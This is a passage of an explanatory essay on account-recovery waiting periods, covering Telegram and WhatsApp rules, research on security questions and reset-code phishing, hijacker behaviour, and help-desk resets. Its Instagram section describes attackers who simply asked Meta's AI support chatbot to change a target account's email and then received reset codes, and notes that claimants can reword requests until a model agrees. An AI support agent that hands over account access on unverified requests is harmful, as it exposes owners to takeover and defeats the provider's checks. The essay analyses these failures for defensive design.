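The messaging service Telegram uses fixed waits. People sign in with a code and can add a password as a second factor. Telegram's *Two-factor authentication* says that someone who has forgotten the password can reset it from a device that is still signed in. If they have access to a recovery email address, they can reset it immediately with an emailed code. Otherwise, Telegram starts a 7-day timer and sends a message with a button that cancels the reset. If nobody cancels, the claimant has to confirm the reset when the 7 days are up. After a cancellation, the claimant cannot ask again until a set date, which limits how often an impostor can pester the owner.

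The wait prevents someone who picks up an unlocked phone from replacing the password that day. Telegram then adds a shorter delay of 24 hours, during which a new password or a newly signed-in device can't be used for actions that require the password, such as making payments or transferring ownership of a channel.

Someone who has the login code for a Telegram account but no signed-in device, password or recovery email can only delete the account and start a new one with the same phone number. Telegram's *Account deletion* says the deletion takes 7 days if the account was active in the past week and its password is more than a week old. Otherwise, Telegram deletes the account immediately. The new account has none of the old chats or contacts, as tginfo's *What To Do If You Forgot Your Telegram 2FA Password* explains. An impostor who controls the phone number can therefore use this process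 to destroy the owner's old messages but not to read them.

The owner can stop the deletion by opening a link that Telegram sends and entering a code texted to the account's phone number. An impostor who has taken over that number will receive the code instead. According to tginfo, an unofficial guide, the owner can also stop the deletion by linking the account to a different number.

Telegram's rule gives no protection to an owner who hasn't used the account for eight days. In the previous section's model, a short wait was also better for owners who are unlikely to respond. But that model counted every takeover as equally harmful, and a permanent deletion may be much worse for the owner than an intrusion they can later reverse.

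WhatsApp lets users add a PIN. According to WhatsApp's *About two-step verification*, users who registered an email address can receive a link to reset it. For those who didn't, LastPass, which makes a password manager, and the advice site Help Desk Geek both report a 7-day wait. According to LastPass, the wait runs from the last successful connection.

### The waits compared

| Request | Length | What sets it | Who is told | What cancels it | Can staff shorten it? |
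|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple account recovery | Several days or more | Information the claimant can confirm | The account's email address; finally, the phone number for the request | Signing in, or activity on a signed-in device | No |
| Google security hold | A few hours or a number of days; earlier given as 6 hours to 30 days | Assessed risk | Recovery phone and email | Denying the request or signing in | No staff route given; a new attempt with better evidence may be faster |
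| Google change of recovery phone | Up to 7 days | A trusted passkey or security key may shorten it | The old phone may still receive codes | The owner can use an old detail to regain the account | No staff route given |
| Microsoft removal of one sign-in method | 30 days | Fixed | Anyone signed in can see the scheduled date | Canceling on the security page | No |
| Microsoft replacement of all details | 30 days | Fixed | The old phone numbers and email addresses | Canceling with access to the old details | No |
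| Telegram password reset | 7 days | Fixed | The Telegram account | Declining the reset | No, according to tginfo |
| Telegram account deletion | 7 days or none | Recent activity and the age of the password | The Telegram account and, according to tginfo, any recovery email | A texted code or a change of phone number | No, according to tginfo |

### Fixed or risk-based waits

A fixed wait is easier to plan around. A Telegram user who starts a password reset on Monday knows that it can finish the following Monday. An Apple user may have to wait three days to learn when the wait will end, and can't tell before starting whether to plan for a few days without the account or a month. Google's wording is even less specific about the length of the wait.

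Basing the wait on risk lets a provider shorten it for most owners. In the previous section's model, which used invented numbers, 10% of claims were fraudulent and the best single wait was about 3 days. Suppose the provider can divide those claims into two groups. Four-fifths look low-risk, and 2.5% of those are fraudulent. The other fifth look high-risk, and 40% of those are fraudulent, so the overall rate is still 10%. The best wait is then about an hour for the low-risk group and 6.6 days for the high-risk group.

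| Policy | Takeover loss per claim | Lockout cost per claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days for everyone | $189 | $135 | $324 |
| 1 hour or 6.6 days, depending on risk | $190 | $41 | $231 |
| The same two waits, but every impostor looks low-risk | $490 | $41 | $531 |

Sorting the claims by risk leaves takeover losses almost unchanged and cuts the harm from lockouts by more than two-thirds. Genuine owners wait less than a day on average, instead of three. But about 13% of them fall into the high-risk group and wait more than twice as long as before. They have probably lost a phone, a number and a familiar computer together, and may be the least able to manage without the account.

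The last row shows what happens if impostors learn to look like owners. They get the short wait, few owners notice in time, and the total cost exceeds the model's $500 per claim with no wait. A thief who takes a laptop from the owner's house and files the claim from the street outside could have a familiar device and location. With a fixed wait, the owner would have three days to object whether the claim came from this thief or from a stranger abroad.

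A provider can make it harder to impersonate an owner by keeping its risk factors secret, but owners then can't tell what would help them. Apple advises that giving more information shortens the delay. This is useful to an owner who can look for an old payment card, but an impostor can also use it to work out what to steal. Apple limits password reset attempts and monitors for fraud, which should make it harder for an impostor to find the shortest wait by trial and error.

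Keeping the length of the wait secret has a more limited benefit. An impostor who knows that the wait is always 7 days can file a claim as the owner leaves for a 10-day trek. If the wait might be anything from hours to weeks, the impostor can't be sure that the owner will be away for all of it. But once Apple has evaluated the request, it tells the claimant, who may be the impostor, when the wait will end. An impostor who learns that it will end before the owner gets home can let it run.

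## What research has found about attacks on recovery

An impostor can avoid a waiting period if the provider instead accepts a guessed answer to a security question, a texted code or an emailed link. Researchers have tested how easily impostors can obtain these, and Google has published data on what hijackers do after they get into an account.

### Security questions

A security question asks for a personal fact, such as a first pet's name, that the account owner gave the provider earlier. In *It's no secret*, Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009) tested the questions that AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo then used for resetting email passwords. Participants answered the questions, and people they knew tried to guess the answers. Acquaintances whom the participants would not have trusted with their email password guessed 17% of the answers. According to *Are Your "Secret Questions" Too Easily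 Answered?*, a blog post about the research, the study involved 130 people, and trusted acquaintances guessed 28%.

Strangers who knew nothing about the owner could do nearly as well. They could guess 13% of answers within five attempts by trying the most popular answers from other participants, although many participants came from the same area, which made their answers more alike. Participants forgot 20% of their own answers within six months.

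Google later studied the same problem with far more data. In *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (2015), Bonneau, Caron and colleagues found that 40% of English-speaking users in the US could not recall the answers to their security questions when they needed them. Their slides describe the data as hundreds of millions of answers and about 11 million recovery claims from 2013.

Some answers to secret questions were very easy to guess. *New Research*, a summary on Google's security blog (Bursztein and Caron, 2015), reports that a single guess of "pizza" would match the favorite food of 19.7% of English-speaking users. Owners' favorite foods also change. According to Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea*, 74% of owners answered this question correctly after a month, but only 47% did after a year.

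Harder security questions mostly locked out account owners. Only 22% of users could recall their library card number, and 9% their frequent flyer number. Some people gave false answers to protect themselves, but many chose the same ones, which made them easier to guess.

Bursztein and Caron also calculated what would happen if Google asked two questions instead of one. The first three rows of the table use their figures. The last row follows from those figures if the two answers are independent and the attacker gets ten guesses at each.

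| What the claimant must answer | Owner fails | Attacker succeeds within ten guesses |
|---|---|---|
| City of birth | 21% | 6.9% |
| Father's middle name | 26% | 14.6% |
| Both | 41% | 1% |
| Either | about 5% | about 20% |

Requiring both answers nearly eliminates successful guesses but locks out two in five owners. This is the same tradeoff as in the earlier two-credential example, but these rates come from real users.

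Bonneau and colleagues conclude that security questions still have some use alongside other signals, but that providers should never rely on them alone. An owner is about 11 times as likely to give the right city of birth as a stranger is to guess it in ten tries, and most companies allow fewer tries.

In 2008, someone broke into the Yahoo account of Sarah Palin, then a candidate for US vice president, by answering questions about facts such as her date of birth and where she met her husband. A waiting period should work well against a stranger who guesses such an answer, because the owner can still object. An acquaintance who knows the answers is more dangerous, because they may also know when the owner will be unable to object.

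### Codes that owners give away

A texted code is much harder to guess than a favorite food, but an attacker may be able to get the owner to hand it over. *The Password Reset MitM Attack* (Gelernter, Kalma and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that begins when someone signs up on a website the attacker controls, perhaps to download a free file. The attacker uses the visitor's email address or phone number to start a password reset on another site, such as Facebook. Facebook texts a code to the visitor, who is expecting one from the sign-up page and types it in there. The attacker can then use it to get into the visitor's Facebook account. This is a man-in-the-middle (MitM) attack, in which the attacker secretly passes messages between two parties.

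Gelernter and colleagues tested this attack on 88 student volunteers who thought they were taking part in a memory experiment. The experiment's website asked for a phone number and said it would text a code. Some students then received a real password reset code from Facebook, identified as such in the message, and 90.5% of them typed it into the experiment's website. The others received a longer message that warned them not to share the code or type it outside Facebook, and 79.5% still typed it in. The researchers did not use the codes to enter the students' accounts, but they confirmed on their own accounts that the attack would work.

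Many students looked for the code without reading the rest of the message, and some read the code from a notification without opening the text. Others noticed Facebook's name but assumed the experiment was using Facebook to sign them in.

Automated phone calls did no better. In another experiment, 68 students received a real call from Google with a reset code. Twenty-nine heard it in a language in which the recording neither named Google nor warned against sharing the code, and all of them gave the code away. The other 39 heard a version that did both but still did not mention a password reset, and only 7 of them withheld the code.

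Two redesigned messages worked much better. When Gelernter and colleagues texted 46 students a long link instead of a code, none copied it into the experiment's page. When they replaced Google's call with one that made people press a button to confirm they had requested a password reset, none of 45 gave away the code. Requiring a choice might also improve the warnings that providers send during a waiting period, because many people who receive a written warning do nothing.

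All the participants were students at the researchers' own college, and they may have trusted an experiment there more than an unknown website. But when Gelernter and colleagues asked 138 other students about free services such as file downloads, only 6 said they would never register with an unknown website or give it their phone number. *Impact Assessment of Password Reset PRMitM Attack with Two-Factor Authentication* (2018) reports that most of the vulnerable sites later tried to fix the problem, but it was unclear whether their changes were enough to protect careless users.

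Sites that accept a texted code usually allow the reset at once. If they imposed a wait, they could warn the owner again hours later, when the owner had left the attacker's sign-up page and would be less likely to mistake the warning for part of the registration. The wait would have to start when someone used the code, because otherwise the attacker could save the code for a convenient time. Gelernter and colleagues found that codes remained valid for 15 minutes to 24 hours, so an attacker who obtained one at noon could sometimes use it while the owner was asleep. Al Maqbali and Mitchell found an emailed reset link that still worked after five months.

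### Second factors that websites remove on request

Two-factor authentication creates another recovery problem when the owner still knows the password but has lost the phone. In *We've Disabled MFA for You*, Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023) tested how 71 websites handle this. They opened an account on each site, turned on two-factor authentication and waited a week. They then tried to get in without the second factor or any backup codes, but with access to the account's email address. If a site had no automatic way to do this, they wrote to its support staff that they had lost a backpack containing their phone and wallet.

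Amft and colleagues regained 37 of the 71 accounts (52%) and lost 30, while 4 sites never answered. Six of the recovered accounts used email as the second factor, which the researchers still had access to. Without those six, they recovered 31 of 65 (48%). In a similar test they cite, Gerlitz and colleagues also recovered about half of their accounts.

Access to the mailbox was enough for 26 of the 37 recovered accounts. Four sites removed the second factor immediately without asking anything. Others asked for details such as the date the account was created or the usual sign-in location, some of which an intruder could find in the mailbox. On two sites built for teams, support asked the account's administrator to approve the request. Because the researchers were the only users, the request went to the same mailbox and they approved it themselves.

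These results suggest that a stolen mailbox can open more accounts than written sign-in rules indicate. In Wang's analysis of such rules, email alone was enough to get in at 18% of sites with two-factor authentication turned on. In Amft's test, the mailbox was enough at 20 of 65 sites (31%), excluding accounts that used email as the second factor. The two studies chose different sites, and Amft's researchers also knew the password, though someone with the mailbox can often reset it. Amft's test accounts were also new and nearly empty, and some sites might have been stricter about a valuable one. One provider said it had let the researchers in because the account was barely used, while others gave the same reason for telling them to open a new one.

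A real owner might have recovered some of the lost accounts. Thirteen sites asked for sensitive documents, such as government ID or bank receipts, which the researchers declined to send. An owner might have sent them, unless the documents were in the lost wallet.

Practice often differed from stated policy. Nine sites let the researchers back in after warning them explicitly that losing the second factor would mean losing the account. Six other accounts could not be recovered, even though the site had given no such warning. No site's recovery process exactly matched its help pages. Of 39 sites that had issued backup codes, 22 let the researchers in without them. An owner who carefully stores these codes may therefore be protected against lockout without being much safer from takeover.

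Three sites used waiting periods of 3 to 14 days, during which they sent several reminders and warnings to the account's main email address. A thief who had taken over the mailbox could delete these messages. If the thief had falsely claimed that the phone was lost, a text to it would still reach the owner.

### Familiar browsers and locations

Some providers ask for more evidence when a recovery request looks unusual. Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues tested this in *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (2024) by trying to recover their own accounts from familiar and unfamiliar browsers and internet connections.

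The researchers tested Google's recovery process from October 2021 to March 2022. When they used an unfamiliar browser, Google asked for an old password, but skipping the question did not change the rest of the process. If a phone was signed in to the account, Google usually asked the owner to press a button on it. When both the browser and the connection were unfamiliar, the phone also showed three numbers, and the owner had to choose the one that matched the recovery page. This makes it harder to approve someone else's request by accident, though a random tap will be right a third of the time.

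Google also used a 48-hour wait. It offered this option for accounts protected by texted codes, when the claimant could receive a code on the phone but could not open the account's own email. The claimant registered a new email address, and Google sent a password reset link there two days later. In the meantime, Google notified the owner, who could stop the process. Google offered this option only in a familiar browser, and in an unfamiliar one such a claimant could not recover the account at all.

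In these tests, the wait was therefore an extra check on people who already had fairly good evidence. The woman who lost her phone and was using a borrowed laptop would not have been offered the wait. A burglar who took both her phone and her usual laptop might have been offered it, and if the warnings went to those devices, the two-day wait would have done little to protect her.

A procedure that had given the researchers access after 48 hours sometimes ended in refusal on another day, even with the same account, browser and connection. Google was probably using signals that the study did not vary.

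In early 2023, Büttner and colleagues tested how LinkedIn, Amazon, Dropbox and the game store GOG handled normal and suspicious account recovery attempts. For the suspicious attempts, they used Tor, a browser that hides the user's location. LinkedIn responded by making them solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, up to five times before it sent an email code as usual. Amazon also used CAPTCHAs, but not consistently, while Dropbox and GOG treated suspicious and normal attempts alike.

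A puzzle, like a rate limit, hardly slows someone who has stolen one person's mailbox. A wait with a warning to another device would be more useful. The researchers tested only a few accounts, all their own, so the study cannot show how often either measure stops impostors.

### What hijackers do after getting in

*Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko et al., 2014) studied people who broke into Google accounts by hand, mostly to cheat the owners' friends out of money. Google saw about 9 such cases a day per million active users in 2012 and 2013. That would be about 1 account in 300 over a year, if no account was hijacked twice. The study left out attackers who knew the victim or had physical access to the victim's devices, so it offers little evidence about abusive partners or relatives.

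Most of these hijackers probably got the password through phishing, or tricking people into entering it on a fake page. To see how fast they acted, the researchers entered the login details of 200 decoy accounts on phishing pages. Hijackers tried to get into 20% of the accounts within 30 minutes and half within 7 hours. In real hijackings, they spent about 3 minutes deciding whether an account was worth using. If it was, they spent another 15 to 20 minutes searching it and looking for ways to make money.

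A recovery wait doesn't prevent this kind of break-in, because the hijacker signs in with the right password and doesn't need to go through recovery. It may even help the hijacker. In a common scam, the hijacker wrote to the owner's contacts that the owner had been robbed abroad and needed a loan. This took at least a day or two, since the contacts had to reply and receive instructions for sending the money. If the hijacker had changed the password and the provider made the owner wait three days to get back in, the hijacker would have time to finish the scam.

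Hijackers tried to gain time by changing passwords, replacing recovery phone numbers and email addresses, and deleting messages and contacts so that the owner could not warn anyone. In 2012, some turned on two-factor authentication with their own phones but stopped when it did not work. Others left the owner in control and hid what they were doing. In a sample of 575 hijacked accounts from November 2012, 15% had a rule forwarding email to the hijacker, and 26% had a new reply address to divert answers from friends.

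In October 2011, in 46% of cases where hijackers changed the password, they also deleted the owner's email in bulk. By November 2012, after Google had begun letting owners restore deleted messages and settings, the share had fallen to 1.6%. Changes to recovery details fell from 60% of cases to 21% over the same period. Letting owners undo the damage may therefore deter hijackers from causing it, even without a delay.

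#### How quickly owners responded

Bursztein and colleagues also looked at 5,000 hijacked accounts that Google had returned to their owners. The owner started recovery within an hour of Google flagging the account as hijacked in 22% of cases, and within 13 hours in half of them. The researchers attribute the fastest responses to notifications sent by text or to a second email address.

If half of the owners who object did so within 13 hours (k ≈ 1.3), the best wait in the earlier cost model would fall from about 3 days to about 1.9. But the 5,000 accounts include only owners who got back in, and many of them had also found themselves locked out, which is harder to overlook than an email. Owners who receive only a warning may be slower to object.

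Success depended heavily on the recovery method. In February 2013, 81% of claims using a texted code succeeded, as did 75% of those using email. For people with neither option, Google used security questions, other tests of knowledge and manual review, and only 14% of these claims succeeded. Some of the failed claims may have come from impostors, so these figures don't measure lockout exactly. But 14% is far below the 60% of US English speakers in Bonneau's study who could remember their security answers. Google did not accept a correct answer as sufficient proof, so it probably refused many owners who could remember theirs.

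Email recovery failed partly because people had mistyped their recovery address or no longer used it. About 5% of messages bounced. Bursztein and colleagues also estimated that 7% of recovery addresses had been recycled, meaning the email provider had closed the old account and let someone else register the same address. Google did not offer email recovery if it saw signs of recycling. A warning sent during a waiting period could fail to reach the account's owner for the same reasons, and could even go to a hijacker who had registered the address on purpose.

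These figures are more than ten years old, and Google's defenses and the hijackers' methods have changed since then. They are still useful because they come from real break-ins, whereas Gelernter, Amft and Büttner studied volunteers or their own accounts.

### Which attacks a wait would stop

None of these studies tested an attack against a waiting period or counted how many impostors it stopped. Apple and Google could measure this from their records of denied claims. The verdicts in the table are inferences based on how each attack works and on the assumption that the provider warns the owner when the wait begins.

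| Attack | Would a wait stop it? | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger guesses a security answer | Probably | The owner notices the warning and objects |
| An acquaintance guesses a security answer | Sometimes | The acquaintance may choose a time when the owner is away |
| An attacker tricks the owner into giving up a reset code | Often, if the wait starts when the code is used | A later warning must make clear that someone is resetting the password |
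| Someone with the owner's mailbox asks a site to remove the second factor | Mostly slows it | The site must also send warnings somewhere other than the mailbox |
| A thief files a claim from the owner's stolen phone and laptop | Mostly slows it | The owner needs another device that receives warnings and can object |
| A bot files claims for thousands of accounts | Stops many of them | Owners must not receive so many warnings that they ignore them |
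| A hijacker signs in with a stolen password | No | The hijacker does not use recovery, and a wait can delay the owner's return |
| A hijacker replaces the recovery phone and email | Often, if the old details keep working during the wait | The owner must act before they expire |

A provider could protect more owners by making everyone wait, including people who have a texted code. But most people who reset a password this way have probably forgotten it, and they would all be locked out during the wait. In the earlier cost model, which uses invented numbers, the best wait is zero when fewer than about 2.4% of claims are fraudulent. A provider may therefore be right to allow these resets immediately and require a wait only when claimants have weaker evidence, even though this gives attackers a reason to target the codes.

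## When support staff or support bots reset accounts

A claimant who fails a provider's automated checks may still be able to ask its support staff for help. In a support reset, an employee or a chatbot replaces the account's credentials, for example by issuing a new password or removing a lost phone. The employee or chatbot has some discretion over what proof to accept. Amft and colleagues read the help pages of 1,303 websites with two-factor authentication and found that 491 (38%) directed users who had lost the second factor to contact support. This was the most common remedy, slightly ahead of backup codes, which 451 sites offered.

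A support reset can cancel every other safeguard on an account. In the notation used earlier, the sign-in rule X ⇐ P ∧ S requires both a password and a texted code. Let H stand for convincing the help desk. If staff can replace both credentials, then

P ⇐ H and S ⇐ H

so H alone gives access. A waiting period can fail in the same way. If a provider makes people wait a week after filling out a recovery form, but its staff can issue a new password over the phone, an impostor will phone. The owner then has no time to object. Apple and Microsoft close off this route by not letting support staff speed up recovery.

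### The Instagram takeovers of 2026

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through High Touch Support, an AI-assisted tool that Meta had built for people who were locked out. A user could describe the problem and ask for a password reset link by email. Meta said in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, that the system had failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. It sent reset links to addresses that had never been connected to the account, and whoever received the link could choose a new password.

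The attack took little skill. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, hackers said they had asked the chatbot to change the email address on the target's account. eWeek's *Meta AI Support Exploit Hijacks Obama White House Instagram Account* reports that the bot then sent a verification code to the new address, and the attacker typed it into the chat. The code proved that the attacker could read mail at that address, but not that the address belonged to the account's owner. Some attackers also made their connection appear to come from the owner's area, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts*.

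The attackers went after famous accounts and short usernames that they could resell. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, reported that someone had briefly put pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The cosmetics chain Sephora reportedly lost its account too.

Meta reported that 20,225 people were affected, including 30 in Maine, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices*. The listing dates the incident to April 17, and Meta discovered the flaw on May 31, so attackers may have had more than six weeks to use it.

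The true number of takeovers may be lower. Meta counted users who had no two-factor authentication, whose password someone had reset through the tool, and whose accounts an unauthorized person had probably entered. Meta calls this an upper bound because some of the people who reset the passwords may have been the owners. Even after an investigation, Meta could not fully separate owners from impostors. An owner who had lost their old mailbox would also have asked for a link to a new address, so Meta's records might show the same events as in a takeover.

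Accounts with two-factor authentication were safe because the tool reset only the password, and an attacker still needed the second factor to sign in.

#### Was the AI at fault?

Meta says the tool itself "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate code path. 404 Media treated the incident as evidence that handing support to an AI chatbot is extremely risky. Both can be true, because the bot did what strangers asked and the ordinary software behind it sent a link it should have blocked.

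A language model may be a reasonable way to find out what a locked-out person needs, but it is a poor choice as the only check on an address, because a claimant can keep rewording a request until the model accepts it. Ordinary code can compare the address with those on file, and nothing the claimant types in the chat will change the result. Meta promised such a check before it relaunched the tool.

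On May 31, Meta disabled the tool, removed the faulty code path and canceled every outstanding reset link that had come through it. It then required a security check before anyone could use a potentially affected account, and told the owners of those accounts to reset their passwords through verified channels. Meta also began reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

Account owners may have learned of the problem at different times. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, an article in the newsletter "this week in security", mentions reports that Instagram had begun sending password reset notifications within days of discovering the flaw. According to ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026), Meta planned to send the formal notices on June 19, almost three weeks after the discovery.

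#### What a 48-hour wait would have changed

Meta could have waited 48 hours before sending any reset link to a new address, and warned the old address at once. Conditions were unusually good for such a wait. eWeek points out that the attackers didn't need to break into the owner's mailbox, so most of them could not have deleted the warning or canceled an owner's objection.

The number of takeovers this would have prevented depends on how many owners would have responded. If 22% had acted, as in Markert's experiment, they would have stopped about 4,400 of the 20,225 resets, assuming all were fraudulent. With the invented figures from the earlier cost model, they would have stopped about 10,200.

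The objections would also have alerted Meta. If attackers had spread their requests evenly over the 44 days, they would have made about 460 a day. If 22% of owners had objected, Meta would have received about 100 objections a day to resets made through the same new tool. Someone there would probably have found the flaw in April, which would have protected owners who never read their warnings.

The attacks were probably not spread so evenly. According to KrebsOnSecurity, word of the method began circulating on several Telegram channels on May 31, the day Meta shut the tool down. With a 48-hour wait, every request from the last two days would still have been pending, and Meta could have canceled them. This might have protected the Obama White House account, which the attackers defaced that weekend, even if nobody was checking its old mailbox.

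A wait would have helped only if attackers couldn't use the same bug to skip it. It would also have kept owners out for two more days, and Meta's letter gives no figure for how many owners the tool had helped. Meta could have limited these delays by requiring the wait only for people who asked for a link to a new address. Owners who could still open their old mailbox would have received a link immediately.

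Meta's planned fix is stricter than a waiting period. If the tool rejects every address not already on file, it will stop this attack completely, but it will also lock out owners who have lost access to their old mailbox. A waiting period would give those owners a way back in, but it would also allow some takeovers.

### Human help desks

Human support staff make the same mistake as Meta's tool. The best-documented case is a lawsuit that Clorox, the bleach maker, filed in July 2025 against Cognizant, which ran its employee help desk. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes the complaint in detail.

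According to Clorox, on August 11, 2023, a caller posing as an employee asked the help desk to reset a password for Okta, a service that manages sign-ins. The agent asked the caller to connect to the company network first. The caller had no password for that either, so the agent reset both passwords. The caller then said that the second factor on a Microsoft account wasn't working, and the agent reset it too. In further calls the same day, the caller got more resets and had the help desk change the phone number that received the employee's texted codes.

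The caller used this access to learn about Clorox's network, then posed as a second employee, who worked in IT security. In two more calls, the caller obtained two more resets and privileged access to the network. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours but still had to take its systems offline, stop manufacturing and process orders by hand.

Clorox's rules required the agent to use a verification tool called MyID or, if that was unavailable, to ask for the caller's username and the name of their manager. Clorox alleges that the agent did neither. The second check would have been weak anyway, because an impostor who has studied a company may know the name of an employee's manager.

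The rules also required the help desk to email the employee and the manager after a reset. Clorox says the help desk never did. The email to the manager could have been especially useful, because it would have gone to a mailbox the caller had not asked to have reset. But the intruder would already have had access by the time the manager could respond.

Clorox puts its losses at $380 million. About $49 million of that went to repairs, and most of the rest came from products it could not ship. It has received $100 million from insurers. Cognizant says Clorox hired it for a narrow help-desk service, that it performed this service reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity.

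The complaint is one side's account and includes only partial transcripts of three calls. Maxie Reynolds, a security expert not involved in the case, said a fair judgment would need the full transcripts (Insurance Journal, *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking*, 2025). In March 2026, a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the lawsuit continue (Atkins, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*, 2026).

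Attackers got into the retailer Marks & Spencer's systems on April 17, 2025, through what its chairman, Archie Norman, called "sophisticated impersonation". He told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee in *Oral evidence* (2025) that they posed as a particular person and had that person's details. The attack also involved a third party, which Norman did not name. Marks & Spencer noticed the intruders two days later and estimated that the attack would cost it £300 million in profit, before insurance and other recoveries.

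Norman did not say that a help desk had reset a password, or what checks the attackers had passed, so a support reset is unconfirmed. The case still shows why personal details are poor proof of identity. Marks & Spencer had 50,000 people working on its systems, and Norman pointed out that an attacker needed to be lucky with only one of them.

Less is certain about the September 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts. Scripps News reports that hackers impersonated an employee and called the IT help desk to get into the network. A widely repeated version says the call took ten minutes, but BTW Media notes that MGM's public filings do not confirm this or show exactly how the hackers got in. The help desk's checks are therefore unknown. The security company SOCRadar puts the financial impact at around $100 million, some of which MGM expected its insurance to cover.

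The Clorox and Instagram cases differ in how much support could replace. Meta's tool could change a password, so a second factor still protected the owner. If Clorox's version of events is right, the help desk could replace the password, the second factor and the phone number, so two-factor authentication gave no protection. A company can limit the damage from a deceived agent by not letting any single agent replace everything.

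### What NIST asks of recovery

NIST's 2025 standard accepts four general kinds of evidence for account recovery:

- a saved recovery code, which the owner received earlier and keeps offline
- an issued recovery code, which the provider sends to an address the owner has registered for recovery
- a code sent to a guardian, who passes it on to the owner
- repeated identity proofing, in which the claimant goes through some of the original identity checks again

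A saved code must contain at least 64 random bits, which allows about 18 billion billion possible codes. The provider must cancel it after one use and give the owner a new one. An issued code can be as short as six digits, which allows only a million possibilities, so NIST limits how long it stays valid. Providers must limit guesses at both kinds of code.

| Where the provider sends the code | Longest it may stay valid |
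|---|---|
| Text message or phone call | 10 minutes |
| Email | 24 hours |
| Postal address in the contiguous United States | 21 days |
| Postal address elsewhere | 30 days |

Codes sent to guardians may last an extra 24 hours. The texted and spoken codes that Gelernter and colleagues tested would all have exceeded NIST's time limit. A mailed code also makes the claimant wait for delivery, which gives the owner time to notice a letter they didn't ask for.

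To recover an account with two-factor authentication, the claimant needs two codes of different kinds, or one code and another working credential such as the password. Someone whose identity the provider has checked before can repeat that check instead. The woman who lost her phone after changing her number could get back in with her password and a printed code. If she had only her story, she would fail unless the provider had checked her identity before and she could repeat the check.

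The highest level of identity checking involves an in-person session. Recovering an account at this level requires a biometric comparison, such as matching the claimant's face to the one recorded at that session.

NIST also allows other methods, including talking to a support agent, if the provider bases them on a risk analysis and documents them. A company can therefore give its agents discretion, but it must decide in advance what they may accept. NIST's list of general methods doesn't include a manager's name, so a help desk that wanted to rely on one would have to justify the choice.

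After every recovery, the provider must notify the owner and explain clearly what to do if they did not request it. NIST requires providers to support at least two notification addresses per account and to send the notice to all of them, though they can usually skip postal addresses. They must send a letter if the only other address is the one that received the recovery code, because otherwise an intruder in that mailbox would receive both the code and the warning.

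NIST permits a wait but does not require one. A provider can follow all these rules and still hand over the account at the moment it sends the notice, so the owner learns about a takeover quickly but can't prevent it.

The standard didn't bind Meta, but it would have prohibited Instagram's mistake. It requires an issued code to go to a recovery address that the owner has set up, so a claimant can choose among the addresses on file but can't supply a new one as proof of ownership.

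### How much discretion staff should have

The case for discretion is that no list of rules covers every honest owner. An owner may have lost every device in a house fire, or may need a relative to speak for them after a stroke. A human support agent can ask questions nobody planned for and accept proof that the rules leave out. Without one, these owners may never get back into their accounts.

Staff can also notice when something is wrong. Clorox argues that the caller's trouble with the second factor, right after two missing passwords, should have been a warning sign. Each request was ordinary by itself, so a system that checked them separately might have approved them all, but an attentive agent could have become suspicious of the series.

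But an impostor can tell the same unusual story as an honest owner. The agent often has no more evidence than an automated system would, apart from how the caller sounds, and a practiced impostor may sound more convincing than an owner in distress. The agent also has an incentive to grant the request, because refusing an owner brings an immediate argument, while the harm from helping an impostor comes later and usually falls on someone else.

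An impostor can also keep calling until someone says yes. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each agent wrongly grants 2% of fraudulent requests and decides without knowing about earlier calls. An impostor who calls 20 times then succeeds with probability

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

A shared record of refused requests would make it harder for an attacker to keep calling until an agent agrees, because the twentieth agent would see the previous 19 attempts. Staff would have to treat the record as a reason for caution rather than proof of fraud, since desperate owners also call repeatedly.

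A flaw in a support chatbot can expose more accounts than a mistake by one human agent. An agent handles one call at a time, and a trick that works on one agent may fail on the next. Anyone who learned the method could exploit the flaw in Meta's tool, and it may have affected 20,225 accounts. But Meta could also turn the tool off for everyone on the day it found the problem, which is faster than retraining a call center.

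Some providers give staff no power to restore access. Others could let staff keep some discretion but limit the harm a mistake can cause.

#### Call-backs

In a call-back, the agent hangs up and calls the number on file. This stops an impostor who knows the owner's details but doesn't have the phone. It doesn't work for an owner who has changed numbers, and it helps a thief who has the phone. The number must also have been on file for some time, because an impostor may have had it changed. At Clorox, the impostor had the help desk change the employee's phone number, so a later call-back would have reached the impostor.

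#### Two approvers

A company can require a second person to agree to each reset. If two agents judge independently and each wrongly grants 2% of fraudulent requests, both will wrongly grant the same request 0.04% of the time. An impostor who calls twenty times then has about a 0.8% chance of getting a reset, instead of 33%. But if each agent also wrongly refuses 10% of genuine owners, the share of owners turned away rises from 10% to 19%.

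Two agents who hear the same story and look at the same forged document will often make the same mistake, so the real improvement would be smaller. The second approver should know something that the first doesn't. At work, the second approver could be the employee's manager, who can recognize a voice or walk over to a desk. Most people have nobody in that role for a personal email account. Even on a team account, the second approver may be the claimant, as when Amft's researchers approved their own requests.

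#### Staff who can start a wait but not skip it

A provider could also let staff decide whether a claim can go ahead, while software sends the warnings and runs the waiting period. An agent could accept an unusual story, such as losing everything in a fire, and start the claim that day. If the story was false, the owner would still have time to object. The agent could ask for more proof or extend the wait, but could not shorten it or change where the warnings went.

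This fits the advice of ScrambleID, which sells identity software, to design assisted recovery on the assumption that the caller is an attacker. ScrambleID also recommends recording the evidence and the approver's name for every recovery that starts from nothing, and having auditors review a sample each month. These records would let a company identify an agent who approves too many requests, or an impostor who has tried several agents.

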